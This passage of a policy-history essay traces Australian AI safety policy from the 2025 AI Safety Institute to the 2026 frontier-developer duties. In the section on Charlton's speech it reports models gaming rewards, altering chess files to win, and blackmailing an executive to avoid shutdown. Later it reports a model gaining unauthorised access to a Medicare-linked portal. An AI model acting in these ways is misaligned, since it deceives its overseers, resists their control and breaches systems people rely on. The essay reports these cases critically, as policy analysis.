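Ayres and his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, announced the Australian AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 25 November 2025. The idea already had wide support. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that the Business Council of Australia and the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) had called for an institute. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, had said Australia "desperately" needed one. An institute imposes no duties on companies,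 so it was much easier for a business lobby to support than the guardrails.

Several organisations claimed some credit. ATSE (2025) was pleased that the government had taken up its recommendation, but it had published that recommendation only the week before, and Ayres said work on the institute had been under way for months. Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) described the decision as a response to calls from the AI safety community since 2023. The campaign had asked early enough that it could have influenced the decision, but other groups had too.

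Ministers gave a different explanation. At the press conference, recorded in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (2025), Charlton said that Australia had "committed to establish an AI Safety Institute" at the Seoul summit and was now doing so. He also argued that any rules made today would be out of date within six or twelve months, while an institute could keep learning. This is a good reason to have an institute, but a weaker reason to reject the guardrails, because they mostly required processes such as testing and record-keeping, which don't become obsolete with each new model.

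### What the released briefings show

The department later released some of its internal advice under freedom of information law. In a November 2025 briefing to ministers, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), officials wrote that announcing the institute would reaffirm Australia's commitment to working with international partners on AI safety. They based that commitment on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and a statement from the Paris summit of February 2025. They also called the institute a key part of the regulatory approach the government was about to announce.

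The visible text of the briefing does not mention the campaign. But the department blacked out much of the document, mostly under exemptions for cabinet material, internal deliberations and international relations. Any discussion of why the government chose to fund an institute, or who had persuaded it, could well be in those passages, so the campaign's absence from the visible text is only weak evidence that it had no influence.

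In the briefing, officials wrote of a commitment to collaborate, which is close to what Australia had signed at Seoul. At the press conference, Charlton and Ayres spoke of a slightly different commitment, to build an institute, as the campaign had in its May message to them. They may have got this from the campaign, or from Husic or his staff, but the released text doesn't show which.

### The institute as designed

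In a further briefing in February 2026, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out the institute's budget and structure. It would receive $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26 and $7.9 million a year after that. It would be a branch of the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division, with four teams:

- Emerging AI Risks would track new developments, and harms that were already occurring.
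- Technical AI Safety Evaluation would test advanced systems and do safety research.
- AI Risk Advisory would advise agencies and regulators, and work with outside experts and the intelligence community.
- AI Regulatory Engagement would handle requests from other public bodies and track what regulators did about the risks.

The department planned to be testing frontier models in-house by 30 April 2026. The institute would have "no statutory powers" and would not enforce anything, so it would need developers' cooperation to examine anything they had not made public. It would not advise the public directly. The National AI Centre, another part of the department, would pass the institute's findings on to businesses and the public.

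Ministers had made the institute sound stronger. Ayres and Charlton (2025), in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, promised it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". The news agency AAP took this to mean a "national watchdog" in *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* (2025). A week later the government said more carefully that the institute would help existing regulators secure compliance, and by April 2026 it was saying the institute "will not be a regulator".

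The institute had no enforcement powers, but the campaign had never asked for them. Its design included the testing, research and advice the campaign wanted, but not the independence. As a branch of the department, the institute answered through senior officials to the minister, and the same department promotes the adoption of AI.

The institute's budget works out at about $7.5 million a year, compared with roughly $11 million in Singapore and $10 million in Canada, according to figures from the ADM+S Centre. Canada has about 50% more people than Australia, so the two countries were spending similar amounts per person, but testing a frontier model doesn't cost less in a smaller country.

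Researchers close to the campaign were more concerned about what the institute would work on. Alexander Saeri told Information Age that its mission should centre on frontier risks, and Michael Noetel wanted a leader with credibility in Silicon Valley. The department also gave it the job of monitoring everyday harms and helping regulators respond to them. This made the institute closer to the AI Safety Commissioner that the AHRC had proposed in 2023, though it lacked the proposed commissioner's independence and focus on human rights.

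### The National AI Plan

The government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. In *Keep Australians safe*, the chapter on regulation, it said that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. Each regulator would remain responsible for harm in its own field and report any gaps in the law to the AISI. The government would update laws or pass targeted new ones where needed, and it "will not hesitate to intervene" if that was not enough.

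The chapter contains no mandatory guardrails and no general category of high-risk AI, although high-risk settings had been the government's immediate focus in January 2024. Under the plan, someone unfairly rejected by a recruitment system would have to rely on discrimination, privacy or employment law. The employer and developer would have no extra duties for using or building a high-risk system.

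The government also said less about catastrophe than before. It expected AI to create "new and unknown threats", planned to handle major AI incidents under its existing crisis framework, and mentioned a group of agencies working on AI and synthetic biology. It listed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, among the emerging threats that security agencies were discussing with foreign partners. But the chapter left out loss of control and the word "catastrophic", both of which had appeared in the department's September 2024 paper. The government was retreating from the language the campaign had first asked for just as it granted the campaign's request for an institute.

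This approach is very close to what the Productivity Commission had recommended in August. The commission plausibly influenced the government's choice, especially as its advice had added to the tensions within Labor, though Ayres may have preferred lighter regulation anyway. The final version of the commission's advice came out on 19 December, after the government had made its choice. *Harnessing data and digital technology*, a law firm's summary (Dawson and Amir, 2026), reported that the commission still wanted AI-specific rules only where a gap analysis had proved them necessary.

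Of the three organisations, Good Ancestors had the most to welcome. A week before the plan appeared, it had called the institute a "great start" through the campaign, but warned that the institute's leadership and mission would be critical. HTI and the AHRC had argued against the plan's approach before the government adopted it. HTI had told the commission that relying only on changes to existing laws "will not be sufficient" for harms that cut across sectors, and Finlay had written that voluntary action "cannot replace enforceable rules".

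Digital Rights Watch's *Media Release* (2025) was harsher, saying that the plan "folds to Big Tech", although the group welcomed its ambitions on privacy and worker participation. An analysis carried by the University of Melbourne, *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, pointed out that the government had not said when it would finish overdue reforms to privacy, consumer protection and automated decisions in government. Until those reforms were finished, the plan would rely partly on laws that the government's own reviewers had found inadequate.

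### The reply to the Senate

The Senate committee that had heard from the campaign in 2024 published its report that November. Its main recommendation was a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI, including general-purpose models, across the whole economy, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. The government tabled its reply on 1 April 2026, more than 16 months later.

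The Australian Government (2026) grouped the committee's recommendations under seven themes and described what it was already doing about each, without marking any recommendation as accepted or noted. Readers therefore have to infer its answers from its actions. It in effect rejected the proposed law, repeating that existing laws would remain the foundation. In response to Pocock's separate call for a safety institute, it could point to one it had funded.

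The reply contained some progress for the human rights groups, mostly in the work of other departments. The Attorney-General's Department was developing a legal framework for automated decisions in government services, which the Robodebt royal commission had recommended and HTI had listed as a priority. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act would also have to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions. That is much weaker than the notice the AHRC had asked for in 2023, because a general statement doesn't tell people when a computer has decided their case. The government was still considering a right to ask how such a decision was made.

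Hunter Jay, a software engineer who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, had made a submission to the inquiry and was glad the institute was going ahead. But in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, Jay (2026) argued that the government had ignored the two most important risks. One was the misuse of highly capable models to create diseases or attack critical infrastructure, which he thought would become easier as more powerful open-weight models appeared. The other was loss of control over AI, which he thought possible within two to five years. He also thought the institute's budget was too small, and that it was being set up too slowly, for dangers on that scale.

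Jay was right about loss of control, which the government did not discuss in its section on safety and regulation. He was a little too harsh about misuse. The government did say that AI would "almost certainly amplify and reshape existing national security risks", and it again mentioned the group on synthetic biology. It also said the AISI would test frontier models for safety. But it proposed no duties for the companies that build those models, so if the institute found one that could help someone make a biological weapon, it could warn ministers and regulators but not stop the release.

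## From voluntary guidance to mandatory rules, March to December 2026

In April 2026 the government was still relying on existing laws. Seven months later it promised binding safety duties for the developers of the most advanced AI models. During those months, Good Ancestors kept up its lobbying, much of it in private emails to ministers' offices.

### The emails

DISR, the industry department, released a file of this correspondence under freedom of information law. The emails run from July 2025 to June 2026. Officials blacked out nearly every name, so most individual senders are unknown, but several emails name Good Ancestors as the sender's organisation. The longest thread includes an email delivering the charity's August 2025 report on gaps in the law.

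In July 2025 that thread's author explained to a minister's office how an AI Act might work. The Act would only oblige developers and deployers to follow best-practice safety standards. The minister or a regulator would set those standards in delegated legislation, which can be made under an existing Act without passing a new one, and could update them as the technology changed. Aviation law already works this way. When Charlton argued four months later that any AI rules written then would soon be out of date, his government had already received this proposal, which was meant to avoid that problem.

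Contact became more frequent in November 2025. On the 17th, a sender writing for Good Ancestors and Global Shield, a group that works on catastrophic risks, asked for the National AI Plan to include a safety institute and incident reporting. Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, had just disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for cyber espionage, and the sender pointed out that this disclosure was voluntary. A proposal for an institute followed in the same thread on the 20th. The sender said Gradient Institute had helped draft it about a year earlier. On the 24th, Charlton's office asked the charity for a chat and received a ready-to-use quotation praising a safety institute. Ministers announced the institute the next day.

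So Charlton's office knew the charity's arguments and wanted its endorsement, but this doesn't prove that the charity brought about the institute. Ayres said work on the institute had been under way for months. A proposal sent five days before the announcement can't have started that work, although an earlier copy might have. The file also contains only one side of the lobbying, so it doesn't show whether HTI, the AHRC or the AI companies had as much access.

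### Screening synthetic DNA

The emails contain more detail about a smaller request, for mandatory safety screening of all imported synthetic DNA. Laboratories order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers to develop vaccines and improve crops, but someone could use the same material to build a pathogen. In the email of 20 November, the sender suggested that the National AI Plan announce the screening. A staff member replied that evening that they had "followed up with the Department re synthetic DNA".

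The plan came out twelve days later. It mentioned a group of agencies working on AI and synthetic biology but did not require screening. The sender had already heard of this group, so the exchange may have added, at most, a mention of existing work to the plan.

Australians for AI Safety tried again on 4 May 2026 with an open letter to Julie Collins, the agriculture minister, whose department controls biological imports. More than 125 people signed it, including biosecurity specialists, the philosopher Toby Ord, the independent MP Kate Chaney and Greg Sadler. None listed HTI, the AHRC or Gradient as an affiliation. The coordinator copied in Ayres and Charlton.

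The signatories argued that a would-be attacker had once been held back mainly by a lack of expertise, which AI could now supply. They cited a study in which an AI model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. That is a long way from building a weapon, but their remedy didn't depend on how far AI had come. An attacker would still need the materials, and Australia could control those at the border. They asked Collins's department to:

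- issue import permits only for synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is
- give priority to background checks on people applying for higher-risk permits
- review the wider rules with the AI Safety Institute and others, including those for DNA made in Australia and for benchtop machines that print it.

The campaign had adapted to the government's new approach. The signatories cited the National AI Plan's reliance on existing regulators and asked one of those regulators to use a power it already had, rather than asking for an AI Act. The chair of Electronic Frontiers Australia also signed, which fits his organisation's preference in 2023 for general laws.

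The letter's promise of no additional burden on Australian researchers was a little optimistic, because a laboratory whose supplier didn't screen would have to find another one. The industry department's file contains no reply from Collins, though her own department might hold one.

### The training permit

The charity Good Ancestors partly sided with the AI industry on copyright. AI companies wanted legal certainty before training models in Australia, and SBS, a public broadcaster, reported that Anthropic had lobbied for clarity on copyright in exchange for a $21.6 billion investment. In March 2026 Good Ancestors prepared a two-page brief on a visit by Anthropic to send to politicians and journalists. It told a government contact that its position on copyright was "a slightly uncomfortable landing for us", because it usually called for more regulation, but it thought the companies had the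 stronger arguments.

By May it had turned this view into a two-part proposal. Under the first part, a company could get a permit to train AI in Australia without copyright restrictions if it paid the government a tiered fee, gave Australian rights holders a practical way to opt out, and met the government's expectations for data centres. Under the second, the government would pay creators from a public fund modelled on the scheme that compensates authors when libraries lend their books. The charity kept the two parts separate to avoid constitutional problems with linking them, and so that the fund would not look like a licensing scheme.

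Charlton's office scheduled a half-hour video call about the paper for 19 May. Some invitees had industry department email addresses, but Charlton's staff used these too, so the invitation doesn't show whether any public servants took part. The next day his office introduced the charity to the Attorney-General's copyright adviser.

The charity did not get the policy it wanted. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no company should train AI on Australian work without the artist's control, including control of the price. "Anything less, is theft," he said. Under the charity's scheme, artists could have opted out, but those who stayed in would have had no say over the price. *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, noted that Albanese also continued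 to rule out a general copyright exception for text and data mining. The charity insisted that its permit was not such an exception.

### Charlton's speech and the institute's first months

The April reply to the Senate had left out loss of control over AI. On 7 July, Charlton made it the main subject of *AI Safety Forum*, a speech to researchers and civil society groups in Sydney. He said the defining question of AI safety was whether "humans remain in control of what AI does", and gave three examples of systems behaving in ways nobody had intended.

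In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it with points. The AI circled endlessly in a lagoon, hitting targets and other boats, and outscored human players without finishing the race. In 2025 researchers asked leading models to beat a powerful chess program. One model that was losing reasoned that it had to win but "not necessarily to win fairly", and altered the files that stored the pieces' positions. In the third case, also from 2025, an AI agent managing a fictional company's email found messages showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of trials.

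Charlton acknowledged that researchers had engineered the blackmail scenario. The three cases show that models can pursue a goal in ways their developers didn't want, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use. Charlton argued that Australia should act while such behaviour was "still confined to the testing lab". By then an OpenAI model had already got into an Australian government website, but OpenAI did not disclose this until September.

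The signatories of the 2023 letter had wanted a minister to take these risks seriously, and Charlton now did so at length. He also made a version of the campaign's aviation argument, saying that aircraft need airworthiness certificates and that unaligned AI should not run critical infrastructure. But he proposed no certificate for AI and continued to rely on existing regulators, as the National AI Plan did.

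The AISI was at least operating under Kate Conroy, and its staff included people who had worked at Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. Fraser (2026), writing for the ADM+S Centre, called the appointment of its general manager "an important milestone". In May it gained access to testing methods and expertise through agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts. Charlton said the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month, but this doesn't show whether the department met its goal of testing them in-house by 30 April.

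Australia's AI Safety Institute also has memorandums of understanding with frontier AI companies, according to its *About us* page. These could give it access that it has no legal power to demand, but only while the companies agree.

By July, CSIRO, the national science agency, was leading a research project on how people can oversee and check highly capable AI. A second project, with Gradient, was examining what happens when many AI agents interact. An error or a malicious instruction can spread from agent to agent, even when each agent is working as intended.

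The AISI's choice of agents could plausibly have come from Gradient, which helped to draft the 2024 proposal that identified them as a gap in the work of other countries' institutes. But according to the November 2025 email, other institutes had since begun to fill that gap, so the AISI may have followed them instead.

### The Office of AI

In his speech of 15 July, Albanese also announced that the coordination of AI policy would move from the industry department to a new Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The office would bring together ministers' work and coordinate the design of "Australian Standards for AI". Ayres and Charlton would work closely with it. The AISI and the National AI Centre stayed in the industry department, which kept its technical experts but lost its lead on the rules. Groups that had spent three years writing to the department now had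 to persuade the new office as well.

The standards would be mandatory, and the government aimed to introduce legislation in early 2027. They would write into law the expectations for data centres that the government had published in March. Large new data centres would have to underwrite new power supplies, put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out, and pay for any extra water infrastructure. The standards would also protect artists' and journalists' work.

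None of this dealt with what an AI model might do. In July 2026 Australia was planning binding rules for data centres but had none for AI models. Asked whether the standards would help to build Australian-owned AI, Ayres replied that "we will be legislating standards for large data centres". Albanese said the government did not aim to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk", and that doing so might drive investment away.

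### The consumer safety priorities

Five days later, ministers listed five areas for action in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. The five areas were much closer to what the human rights groups had been asking for.

| Priority | Lead minister | Related request from HTI or the AHRC |
|---|---|---|
| Legislate a digital duty of care, making companies design for safety and address likely harm | Communications | Both wanted enforceable duties that apply before harm occurs |
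| Consult on a second round of privacy reform | Attorney-General | The AHRC had complained about how slowly privacy reform was moving |
| Pursue AI safety at work through a forum of government, employers and unions | Employment | HTI had counted employment rights in its test of risk |
| Examine options in consumer law for risks such as surveillance pricing | Assistant minister in the Treasury portfolio | HTI had counted consumer rights in the same test |
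| Develop a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies | Attorney-General | Both had pressed for this, citing Robodebt |

Only the first of the five priorities was a commitment to legislate, and the rest were promises to consult, examine, pursue or develop. The framework for automated decisions would cover federal agencies but not banks, landlords or private employers. The list did not include an independent commissioner, a ban on particular uses of AI or a moratorium on facial recognition. The industry minister's name was on the release, but he led none of the five priorities.

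The duty of care moved fastest. By November the House of Representatives had amended the bill for it, and the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) examined its provisions on risk assessments, protections for children and complaints. These resemble some of the 2024 guardrails, but the bill amends online safety law, so it is not a substitute for duties on, say, a lender that uses AI to assess loan applications. It also grew out of an independent review of the Online Safety Act more than out of anything HTI or the AHRC wrote to the industry department.

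### The Medicare portal

In September OpenAI reported that in June one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government ordered a rapid review of how it handles AI cyber breaches. The review made 18 recommendations, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), and the government accepted them all. The review advised the government to consider making AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what people intended), and to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules.

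Parliament had already set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, according to *From patchwork to playbook*, a law firm's note to clients by Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026). After the breach came to light, the committee sent Albanese early advice on 12 October. It wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report on safety. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had apologised to the committee and said the company would support mandatory incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

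The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported accusations that the government had vetted the committee's letter of advice before the committee sent it. If it did, the letter is weaker evidence of independent pressure on ministers, since they may have influenced its contents.

### Duties for frontier developers

On 10 November Albanese announced legislation for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce it. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the legislation's six duties would apply to developers of the most advanced models. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier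 model security obligations*, they would also have to assess risks and disclose their safety and security frameworks. The regulator could impose significant penalties.

The safety campaign had asked for much of this, though usually as part of something broader:

| Announced in November 2026 | Earlier request | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation of models | Gradient wanted developers to show in 2023 that a model was safe before release | Allowing an evaluation is a weaker duty than proving safety |
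| Rapid reporting of incidents | Good Ancestors and Global Shield raised it by email in November 2025 | The request concerned the National AI Plan, which came a year earlier |
| Duties aimed at frontier companies | Good Ancestors argued in 2024 against one set of duties for everyone | Very close to the request |
| A regulator with penalties | HTI and the AHRC wanted an independent commissioner from 2023 | Theirs would have covered AI in general and advised as well as enforced |

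The Medicare breach is the most likely reason for the timing. White described the measures as the government's response to it, and the sequence of events fits. In July the planned legislation dealt with data centres and copyright, and Charlton was still describing dangerous behaviour as something found in the laboratory. The new duties followed within about two months of OpenAI's disclosure. The campaign's experts had warned the Senate in 2024 against waiting for an accident, which is roughly what the government did.

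The campaign may still have affected the content of the rules. Campaigners had given ministers' offices arguments for incident reporting and for focusing on developers well before the offices needed them. By October, though, the parliamentary committee was recommending independent checks, and even OpenAI was willing to accept mandatory reporting. Once a breach had occurred, officials could have come up with most of these duties without the charity's arguments.

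HTI and the AHRC gained much less from the announcement. The November duties cover companies that build frontier models, and neither those duties nor the July priorities would create general duties for high-risk uses of AI. An employer could buy a simple CV-scanning program from a small developer without facing the November duties or anything like the ten guardrails of 2024. The government had returned to mandatory rules for the risks that Good Ancestors thought most urgent, and left the rest to existing regulators.

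The joint committee's final report followed later in November and made more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported that the committee backed a safety regulator, wanted a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, and recommended that creators be paid when companies train models on their work. It also asked the government to encourage, rather than require, employers to consult staff before introducing AI tools. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported that the committee supported training frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies that do so.

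None of these recommendations was law when the report came out. When the government announced the duties, it had not set a date for introducing the frontier AI legislation, so companies could not yet know when they would have to comply.
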